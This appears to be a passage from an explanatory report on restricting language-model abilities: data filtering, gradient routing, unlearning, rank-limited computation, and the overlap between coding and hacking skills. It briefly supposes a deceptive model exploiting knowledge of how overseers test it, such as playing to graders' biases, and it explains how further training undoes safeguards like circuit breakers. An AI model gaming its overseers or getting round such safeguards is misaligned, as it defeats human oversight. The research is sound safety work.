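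Entangled tendencies are a problem in themselves for developers who rely on trained refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business may weaken refusals unrelated to that business, as medical training did in most of Sasaki and colleagues' models.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Skills can also overlap because tasks overlap. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a crash in software that reads image files. The model has to work out what the code does with each part of the file. It finds that the code reads a number from the file's header and, without checking the number, copies that many bytes into a space that may be too small. It makes a file that triggers the crash to confirm the fault, then writes the repair and a test to keep the fault from returning.

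Someone attacking the software would need to do all of this except the repair. Turning a crash into control of the machine takes further work, but much of that is careful reasoning about memory, which a good programmer also needs. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it had not trained the model specifically to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but nobody has yet built a model that is excellent at programming and very bad at finding flaws.

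A model that has never read about known attacks or the usual hacking tools would be slower at hacking and would miss tricks that took people years to invent, but it could still find a flaw by reading the code. The switchable model parts in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* are encouraging for restricting specialised knowledge, but they don't establish that a model that is very good at programming would lose the skill of finding flaws if its cybersecurity parts were switched off.

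Often the only difference between a security test and an attack is who owns the machine. An access rule can limit which machines a program connects to, but no change to a model's hacking skill can make it work on a company's own servers and fail on everyone else's.

This kind of entanglement does not depend on how the model stores its abilities. Even if reading code, spotting errors and building test files each had a separate part of the network, a user could ask for them one after another and assemble the attack, as in the aggregation problem, where the pieces are facts instead of skills.

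### Neurons with one job

The way a network stores concepts may also make its abilities hard to separate. A neuron in a language model computes a single number, its activation, and uses it to add a fixed pattern to the numbers that pass between layers. In the 2010s, researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known one, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, removing one concept could damage others that training happened to put in the same neurons.

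Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of these neurons. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread them. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the neuron for cats and cars, for instance, responds to a V shape they share. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

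Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

Other work supports part of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity about as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, the separate network that Hernandez used to build his filters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November to accompany Cammarata's essay, reported measurements from a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons,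 called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, though some had several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

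The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes two researchers who doubt the broader conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. The dispute is partly about how much of a network anyone can explain, which is a harder question than whether a typical neuron has a recognisable job.

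Even if Cammarata is right, clean neurons would not make abilities separable, because a neuron's job is much smaller than an ability. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a small Llama model that adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's job is clear, but a developer who switched it off to make the model worse at hacking would also interfere with its knowledge of the Bible.

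Well-written software also shares parts between tasks. A programmer may write a function with one clear purpose, such as sorting a list, and use it for both the payroll and the staff directory. Deleting that function breaks both. Programmers divide software into small functions partly so that many tasks can share them. Training may produce shared neurons for a similar reason, since a neuron that helps with many kinds of prediction is more useful than one that helps with only one.

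An ability also involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could see how the model recalled the fact, but there was no single place to remove it from.

Larger models also use more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found this in tests of 23 open models, using the limit of 2.9% extra error from Goodfire's experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A developer looking for the boundary of an ability in the largest model would have far more active parts to sort through, even if each one were clear.

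Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a model's features are connected through a shared channel with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Some connections between features would therefore be accidental even if we had a perfect list of the features, and these accidental connections can be large. Someone who tried to isolate an ability by cutting its strongest connections might cut ones that did nothing and leave ones that mattered.

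Neurons that each represented a single concept would still help a developer apply least privilege. If superposition had scattered unrelated concepts across neurons at random, nobody could predict what else removing an ability would break. With single-concept neurons, the developer could compare those active when a model repairs code with those active when it attacks a server. Separating the two abilities would be worth trying if the overlap were small, but a large overlap would be a reason to leave the ability to attack in place and restrict access to it.

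Neurons can help with that restriction too. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

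## Keeping an ability out of a model or removing it later

An administrator can keep a clerk out of the payroll file by never adding the clerk to its access list, or by deleting the clerk's entry later. In both cases the kernel denies the clerk's next request, but a clerk who once had access may still remember the salaries.

Taking away the training text doesn't remove an ability that a model has already learned from it, just as taking back a file doesn't make a clerk forget it. Developers who want a model without the ability can remove the relevant text before training, or let the model learn from it but confine what it learns to a part of the network that they can delete. If they have already trained the model in the ordinary way, they have to try unlearning, which means changing the finished weights to remove the ability.

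### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio to measure knowledge of related but fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory techniques.

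The first stage of their filter was a text search for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target subject. The search passed over 90% of the training documents because they contained fewer than two of these terms. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and discarded those it rated too close to the subject. The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the text search flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

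A model can get 46% of WMDP-Bio right by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breakers, which scramble a model's processing of unwanted requests, pushed scores lower still. The researchers found no noticeable loss in the filtered models on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

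The filtered models still resisted learning the forbidden subject after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Safeguards that earlier researchers had added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breakers also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A company that adapts a model to its own business could therefore undo some safeguards by accident, but not filtering.

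O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a lot, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of training can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and text on real weapons would be harder to obtain. The models were also weak, even by 2025 standards. The unfiltered one answered only about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

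Filtering does not stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies in the prompt. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breakers helped because they disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. None of the defences held against an attacker who could both train the model further and supply relevant text.

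This is a smaller problem for a model without tools, since a user who has found the right passage can read it without the model's help. It is more serious for an agent with a search tool, which may be able to look up whatever the developer filtered out of its training data, so the developer has to restrict the agent's tools as well. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible use for this weakness in models that a company hosts itself. The company could withhold a subject from the model and connect it to a database on that subject only when a trusted user needs it, which is close to granting access on a need-to-know basis.

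The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by adding documents that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology familiarized the models with the vocabulary, which helped them guess.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Skills may be harder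 to filter than either facts or tendencies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit an ability such as offensive hacking, which is closely related to defending computers.

### Filtering word by word

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents is wasteful. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions in one clause that the method reduces food poisoning, a filter meant to remove medical text must either keep that clause or lose the rest of the article. Keeping the clause can matter because models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

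In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology, which is a good test of precision because the two subjects are closely related. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but training did not adjust the weights to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced each marked token with a blank.

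They measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation when they filtered with blanks, and about one-thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The effect of both methods grew steadily with model size, starting from 61 million weights.

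On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no measurable effect on more distant subjects. When asked open-ended health questions, the models produced fluent nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Such answers would pose a different danger to anyone who believed them, so the developer would still have to teach the model to decline medical questions.

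After the same refusal training, models trained with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they did not start refusing ordinary requests. This may be surprising, because the model has to recognise a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford think the models learned to distinguish text like their training data from text unlike it. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble teaching them separate rules for two filtered subjects.

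When Rathi and Radford deliberately switched some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove anything slightly suspicious compensated for poor accuracy, but made the models worse at everything else. A more basic problem is that the classifier finds text about medicine, while the developer wants to remove text that improves the model's medical ability. These were mostly the same text in this experiment, but they might not be for a model that is good at working out withheld facts from permitted ones.

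The trend with size is encouraging, but it may not hold for today's largest models, which are far bigger than 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford say it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through.

### Confining an ability to a part that can be removed

Filtering produces one model for everybody. If a vaccine laboratory needs the virology that was filtered out, the developer has to train a second model or train the first one further. Gradient routing avoids this by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns.

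During training, the gradient determines how each weight changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set parts of the gradient to zero depending on which data the network was learning from, so that data on a chosen subject could change only the weights set aside for that subject.

Cloud and colleagues' simplest example was a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws the picture from them. They allowed the digits 0 to 4 to shape only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the other 16. The network could still redraw every digit from all 32. They then trained a separate decoder to redraw digits from the second 16 alone. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Deleting the first 16 numbers would therefore delete nearly everything the network had encoded about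 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation. When the researchers trained an ordinary version on only half the digits, its encoding also worked well for the other half.

In their next experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the single word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that pass between layers. After training, they found that words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" had also become linked to that position, although they had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Once the chosen position carries something useful for predicting related words, the model makes smaller errors on those words, so training has less to correct elsewhere in the network.

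Absorption makes gradient routing useful when nobody can label all the dangerous text. In a test on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove models' ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they left some of these stories unlabelled, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did. The models also got worse at predicting the other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

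The side effects were more obvious when the researchers tried to remove virology from a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the reserved part damaged the model's predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of virology papers. Brief further training repaired most of the damage to general predictions. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology examples, its prediction error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on general text.

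Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called their version selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the subject to be removed.
2. When the model learns from text labelled as that subject, change only the weights in the reserved part.
3. When it learns from text confidently labelled as something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
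4. When the label is uncertain or missing, train the whole network normally.
5. After training, set all the reserved weights to zero.

They first tried to delete Spanish from a toy model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they removed the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, so that it trained the whole network. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, every Spanish token that the classifier missed would have had its full effect.

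The researchers also measured which weights the unlabelled text would change without masks. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part and English text mostly changed the rest, which is direct evidence of absorption. Leakage fell as the model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Spanish and English have few words in common, so they were easy to separate. Shilov and colleagues therefore also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles (the lenient filter) and another trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well (the strict filter). Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter and less than the lenient one. With masking, reaching a given level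 of general knowledge took 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training, which is a noticeable amount for a large model but far less than training a second one.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the idea to several subjects at once, with a separate removable module for each. In its main experiment, one training run produced a model that could replace five separately filtered models. Developers could use any combination of the modules, so four modules gave 16 possible sets of abilities. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, a model without a subject's module predicted that subject's text about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

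Even at 60%, the model is far from ignorant of the removed subject, but the figure is less alarming than it sounds because much of a small model's improvement on any subject comes from learning language in general, which removing a module cannot undo. With complete labels, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew to 5 billion weights. But the researchers do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

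Confinement has also failed. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to try to keep passages repeated in the training data in their own neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed, and removing them did more damage the longer the model had trained. The rest of the network had evidently come to depend on them. The third step of selective gradient masking is meant to prevent such dependence, but Shilov and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 254 million weights.

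*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest experiments so far, with models of 8 billion weights trained by reinforcement learning and models of 32 billion trained on examples. The experiments add removable modules to a pretrained model and leave its original weights unchanged. This method can therefore confine what the model learns afterwards, but a hazardous subject it learned in pretraining stays in the original weights.

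### Unlearning after training

Researchers often use a method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, as the standard for comparison. It works on the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces for a piece of text. Write h(x) for that list when the text is x, and h₀(x) for the list that the original model produced. Training then tries to minimise

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

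where u is a fixed random direction and c and α are constants. The first term is small when text on the unwanted subject produces the same meaningless numbers whatever it says. The second is small when all other text produces the same numbers as before. The constant α sets how much the developer cares about side effects compared with forgetting.

Training can reach a low score on this formula without erasing what the model knows. It can change a few weights so that they divert the signal, and leave the weights that store the facts almost intact. A user who asks about the suppressed knowledge sees the same failure as if it had been erased, but further training can quickly undo the diversion.

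Shilov and colleagues compared how much biology text each of their Wikipedia models needed to predict biology as well as a model with nothing removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Lenient filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Some of the masked model's resistance may be due to its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later part of its recovery looked much like that of the model with the lenient filter.

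Rathi and Radford found that the advantage of filtering over RMU depends heavily on the filter. The model trained with blanks needed 13 times as much text to gain medical knowledge as their largest RMU model needed to recover it, but the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested another unlearning method, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. Further training reversed most of that method's effect too.

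A model can resist jailbreaks and still have the ability they target. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers did well against several kinds of hostile prompt, but training on Wikipedia text undid them. Sasaki and colleagues produced medical models by unlearning everything except medicine, and these models withstood nearly every jailbreak. That result is useful if users can only send prompts, but it would be weak evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download and change.

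In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to erasing everything a model knows about a named subject. They looked for a direction in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes prompts about that subject from other prompts, and added a small component that shrinks the numbers along that direction. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the effect without the component.

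The test for suppression combined a count of how often the model named the subject with a measure of how much probability it gave to associated words, even if it never wrote them. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, both figures fell to near zero. A smaller Llama model, with 3 billion weights, never named the subject either, but it gave the associated words about three times as much probability as before. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights rarely named the subject but gave the associated words 11 times as much probability as before. The answers alone would have suggested that all three models had forgotten the subject.

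The researchers then asked the larger Llama model indirect questions about the subjects it was meant to have forgotten. These questions recovered information 64% of the time before unlearning and 20% after unlearning with the new method. Four rival methods left the rate between 54% and 75%, and three of them did worse than no unlearning. Two of the four also seriously damaged the model's performance on ordinary text, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 33% and 51%. The new method changed perplexity by less than 3% in most cases.

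This is real progress, but a fifth of the attempts still succeeded. Mahmood and colleagues call their results operational evidence and do not claim irreversible deletion. A named subject is also easier to remove than an ability. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the data to remove. With chemistry or hacking, the model may reconstruct what it lost from harmless knowledge it kept. They also warn that removing one route to a harmful substance could lead a model to find another, and that unlearning may interfere with other safety measures.

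Barez and colleagues suggest a use for unlearning that is closer to Yudkowsky's concerns. Some models know a good deal about how developers train and test them, and unlearning might remove that knowledge. A model with bad aims could otherwise exploit it, for example by appealing to the known biases of the people who score its answers. Rathi and Radford propose filtering similar material, such as descriptions of the tests used to catch a deceptive model. Few jobs require an AI to know how its overseers check its work, so this would be a natural place to apply least privilege. But a capable model might infer much of this knowledge from its situation.

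### Hacking skills in the 2026 Claude models

Developers of the largest models have said little about what they leave out. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked. Anthropic's 2026 statements about hacking are more informative, although they describe results rather than methods.

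When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi described these abilities as similar to those of the previous model, Opus 4.6, though the new model was better overall. Anthropic's efforts could have produced this result, but it could also have happened without them, because abilities improve at different rates from one model to the next. Opus 4.7 was still capable of harm, as it was among the models that got into real organisations' systems during Anthropic's misconfigured hacking exercises.

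Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next models. It intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, according to the Opus 5 announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. The company's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives the same explanation for any hacking skill that model has.

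According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the model got better at finding security flaws but remained far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that both findings come from a test in which models look for flaws and try to exploit them with little human guidance, and that Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* ranks the model first on a coding benchmark.

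This pattern fits the overlap between repairing software and attacking it. Programmers constantly look for flaws but seldom turn one into a working attack, so withholding practice at attacks may have limited that skill. But Mythos 5 is also more capable in general, which may explain part of the gap regardless of what Anthropic left out.

Anthropic also blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits and carrying out penetration tests, SecurityWeek reports. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was the first Opus model launched with cybersecurity and biology safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's top-tier models. Leaving out the training seems to have slowed the growth of a dangerous skill without stopping it, and the company has added restrictions on use as its models improved.

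### Compared with deleting an entry in a list

When an administrator deletes a clerk's entry from a file's access list, the file doesn't change, and the system relies on the kernel to block the clerk's access. The deletion affects only that clerk and that file, and the administrator can confirm or reverse it immediately.

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning an ability in the first place. The limit lasts well under further training because there is no learned ability to recover. But the developer chooses which text to withhold and can only predict which abilities the model will lack as a result. The model may infer the missing knowledge, or a user may supply it. Restoring an ability takes more training.

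A removable module is the closest equivalent to an entry in a permissions list, since a developer can delete or restore it without retraining the model. But an administrator decides what an entry covers, whereas training determines what a module contains. Nobody can tell by inspecting a module called "virology" what other useful knowledge it absorbed or how much virology is stored elsewhere in the model.

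Unlearning leaves part of an ability in the model, with nothing to control access to it as an operating system's kernel controls access to a file. More training or a rephrased question may recover what remains. To confirm that the ability is gone, a developer would have to rule out every such route, and Saltzer and Schroeder found in 1975 that testing cannot do this.

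## Restricting what a model can compute for each request or user

Filtering and unlearning give every user the same reduced model. But a company may want to let a cleared researcher ask about chemical hazards that the model won't discuss with the general public. Rauba and colleagues use this example in *No More, No Less*, the most direct attempt so far to apply least privilege inside a language model. They propose keeping one set of weights and deciding, for each request, how much of the model's computation to make available.

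### Privilege as reachable computation

Because filters and trained refusals leave an ability in the weights, Rauba and colleagues argue, a persistent attacker can still reach it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer with probability p on each try, the probability of getting at least one in n tries is

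1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a thousand, an attacker who tries a thousand times will succeed 63% of the time.

They therefore define privilege as the computation that a model can reach during a forward pass. A number, g, sets the privilege. At the highest value of g, the model works as it did before, and each lower value makes less computation available. Like levels of clearance, each setting must include everything reachable at the lower ones. Methods that save computing time by stopping early on easy requests do not lower privilege, because the full computation is still available for any request that needs it.

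Three components set the privilege for a request. A monitor gathers signals, such as the text of the request, the user's role or an estimate of risk. An allocator uses these signals to choose a value of g, and an enforcer applies that value inside the forward pass. In their experiments, the researchers used only the request as a signal.

The allocator's task is to

minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

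where x is a request, y is the model's answer, r is a score between 0 and 1 for that answer, and E means the average over all requests. In words, the allocator should use as little privilege as it can on average while the average score stays at or above a target, u₀.

This differs from Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, which limits the privileges for each job, because an average can be low even if a few requests get the maximum privilege. If 99 requests run at a setting of 10 and one runs at 1,000, the average is just under 20, but the request at 1,000 might be the dangerous one. The formula also contains no term for harm. An allocator that followed it exactly would give a difficult, dangerous request as much privilege as a good answer required, provided the score counted that answer as a success.

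### Using only part of a matrix

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying lists of numbers by grids of weights, called matrices. The enforcer designed by Rauba and colleagues stores a matrix W as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order and uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = B_g A_g = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here a₁ is the first row of a matrix A, and b₁ is the first column of a matrix B. Each piece computes a weighted sum of the input's numbers, using the weights in a, then multiplies b by that sum and adds the result to the output. The number of pieces in use limits the combined matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary.

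A matrix with two rows and two columns needs at most two pieces. For example, let

- b₁ = (4, 2) and a₁ = (1, 1)
- b₂ = (−1, 2) and a₂ = (1, −1)

The first piece adds the two input numbers and multiplies (4, 2) by the sum. The second piece subtracts the second input number from the first and multiplies (−1, 2) by the difference.

| Input | Sum | Difference | Output with both pieces (g = 2) | Output with one piece (g = 1) |
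|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | (4, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | (5, 0) | (4, 2) |

With one piece, the first output number is always twice the second. No input can produce (3, 4), because the direction (−1, 2) is now unreachable. Both inputs also give the same output, since the output now depends only on the sum of each input's numbers. No prompt can change this while g stays at 1. Setting g back to 2 restores the original matrix immediately.

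However, the guarantee covers only this one matrix. A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. If the matrix above were a whole block running at g = 1, the input (1, 0) would become (5, 2) and the input (0, 1) would become (4, 3). The next block could still distinguish the two inputs and might perform the computation that the restricted matrix cannot. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that a model's computation is not necessarily in one place, so restricting one layer may not entirely remove an ability.

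### Training the lower settings

Singular value decomposition can split any matrix into pieces, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest. Rauba and colleagues applied it to the weight matrices of pretrained models and dropped the smaller pieces. The models became very bad at predicting ordinary text long before the rank (the number of pieces kept) was low, because pretraining had tuned the weights to work only as a complete set.

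They therefore trained the pieces further, repeating these steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of text with all the pieces in use.
2. Run it on the same batch at a lower setting chosen at random.
3. Adjust the pieces to reduce the prediction errors from both runs.

Writing L(g) for the prediction error at setting g, and L(max) for the error at the full setting, each round tries to reduce

e^(−s_max) L(max) + s_max + e^(−s_g) L(g) + s_g

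Training also learns a number s for each setting. A larger s makes that setting's errors affect the pieces less. Adding s to the total stops training from making every s so large that the errors no longer matter.

The researchers applied this method to Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion weights) and Llama 3.2 1B (about a billion), using roughly a billion tokens of general text. Afterward, the models predicted text almost as well at most of the lower settings as at the full setting.

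This training teaches the model to predict text in general as well as it can at each setting. It probably puts the most widely useful computation in the first pieces, but it doesn't sort the pieces by subject or danger. The researchers say there is no reason to think a single rank corresponds to a particular ability. A rank of 300 therefore doesn't identify what a user can do in the way that an entry in an operating system's access list identifies a file.

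### Five ways to allocate privilege

Rauba and colleagues first tested the method on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. The model had to decide whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string of letters was longer than another, or whether a string contained a given shorter string. Lowering the setting hurt performance more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, so an allocator could grant less privilege overall by using high settings only for the hard ones.

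They compared five policies. One always used the full setting, and another always used the lowest. A third used one fixed setting, the lowest that had reached the target accuracy on a separate set of examples. The other two started at the lowest setting and measured the model's uncertainty, which was one minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the uncertainty was above a threshold, one policy moved up a step and tried again, and the other went to the full setting.

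The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, averaged over target accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. Each cell shows the accuracy, then the average rank used.

| Policy | Balanced brackets | Longer string | Contains a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always full | 99% (2,048) | 99% (2,048) | 100% (2,048) |
| Always lowest | 87% (128) | 96% (128) | 76% (128) |
| One fixed setting | 91% (469) | 96% (128) | 92% (597) |
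| Step up when uncertain | 90% (240) | 96% (128) | 89% (291) |
| Jump to full when uncertain | 90% (315) | 96% (128) | 90% (859) |

Stepping up used about half as much rank as the fixed setting on two of the tasks, but part of the saving may come from doing slightly worse, since accuracy on the third task was also three points lower. Stepping up can also require several runs of the model for one answer. Jumping needs at most two runs, but on the third task it used more rank than the fixed setting and was less accurate.

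On the second task, the lowest setting met every target, so the allocator never needed a higher one. The same was true of Llama 3.2 1B on all three tasks, with accuracy between 96% and 98% at a sixteenth of the full rank. This is useful for saving compute but discouraging for restricting a model, because a large cut in rank left these abilities almost intact. A low value of g is therefore not by itself evidence of a weak model.

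Uncertainty is also a poor signal for preventing misuse. It measures how hard a request is for the model, so a difficult question about growing a pathogen would get more privilege than an easy question about cooking. An allocator for security would have to judge whether a request is legitimate, as a filter outside the model does, and a dishonest user will try to deceive it. If the allocator wrongly approves a request, it lifts the limit inside the model, so the limit doesn't prevent the misuse.

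### Suppressing chemistry and biology

A single setting for the whole model cannot separate chemistry from physics, so Rauba and colleagues next gave individual matrices their own settings. They lowered the rank of one matrix at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most changes had a negligible effect, but a few made the model significantly worse at particular subjects.

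They then had a program search for combinations of such changes. The program added one restriction at a time, for up to nine rounds, and kept the eight best combinations after each round. The score rewarded accuracy on the subjects to keep, subtracted twice the accuracy on the subjects to suppress, and heavily penalised any loss of more than one percentage point in a subject to keep. The search found combinations that made the model worse at chemistry alone, or at chemistry and biology together, with little effect on the other subjects.

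This is the closest the paper comes to granting abilities by subject, but the evidence is thin. A model with half a billion weights has little knowledge of chemistry to begin with. The search also tried many combinations and kept those with the best scores, so those scores may be partly due to luck. Testing the chosen combinations on fresh questions would settle this, but the researchers do not describe doing so. The search protected only the subjects on its list, so an unlisted ability, such as giving first-aid advice, could have got worse without affecting the score.

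The search found many combinations that suppressed the chosen subjects, which the researchers take as a sign that selective restriction is feasible. The result may also mean that answering chemistry questions depends on many parts of the network at once, so that damage to any of several parts spoils the answers. In that case, the search would have found ways to disrupt the model's chemistry answers without finding where the model stores its knowledge of chemistry.

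### Whether the ability is gone

Rauba and colleagues also tested whether a lower rank setting removes an ability or only hides it. They trained Pythia-1B on the bracket puzzles, then told it to refuse to answer and write a poem about the moon instead. They also trained a linear probe to read the correct answer from the numbers in the model's last layer. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's own answers were close to chance, but the probe found the correct answer nearly as often as the model gave it when asked normally. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell to around chance.

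This is good evidence that a refusal can leave the underlying computation intact, and that a very low rank can remove that computation. But at those ranks the model could no longer solve the puzzles when asked normally either. The lowest rank in the comparison of policies was 128, where the same kind of model still solved 87% of them. The researchers did not repeat the probe test on the model with suppressed chemistry. That test would have been more informative, because the aim there was to remove one kind of knowledge and keep the rest.

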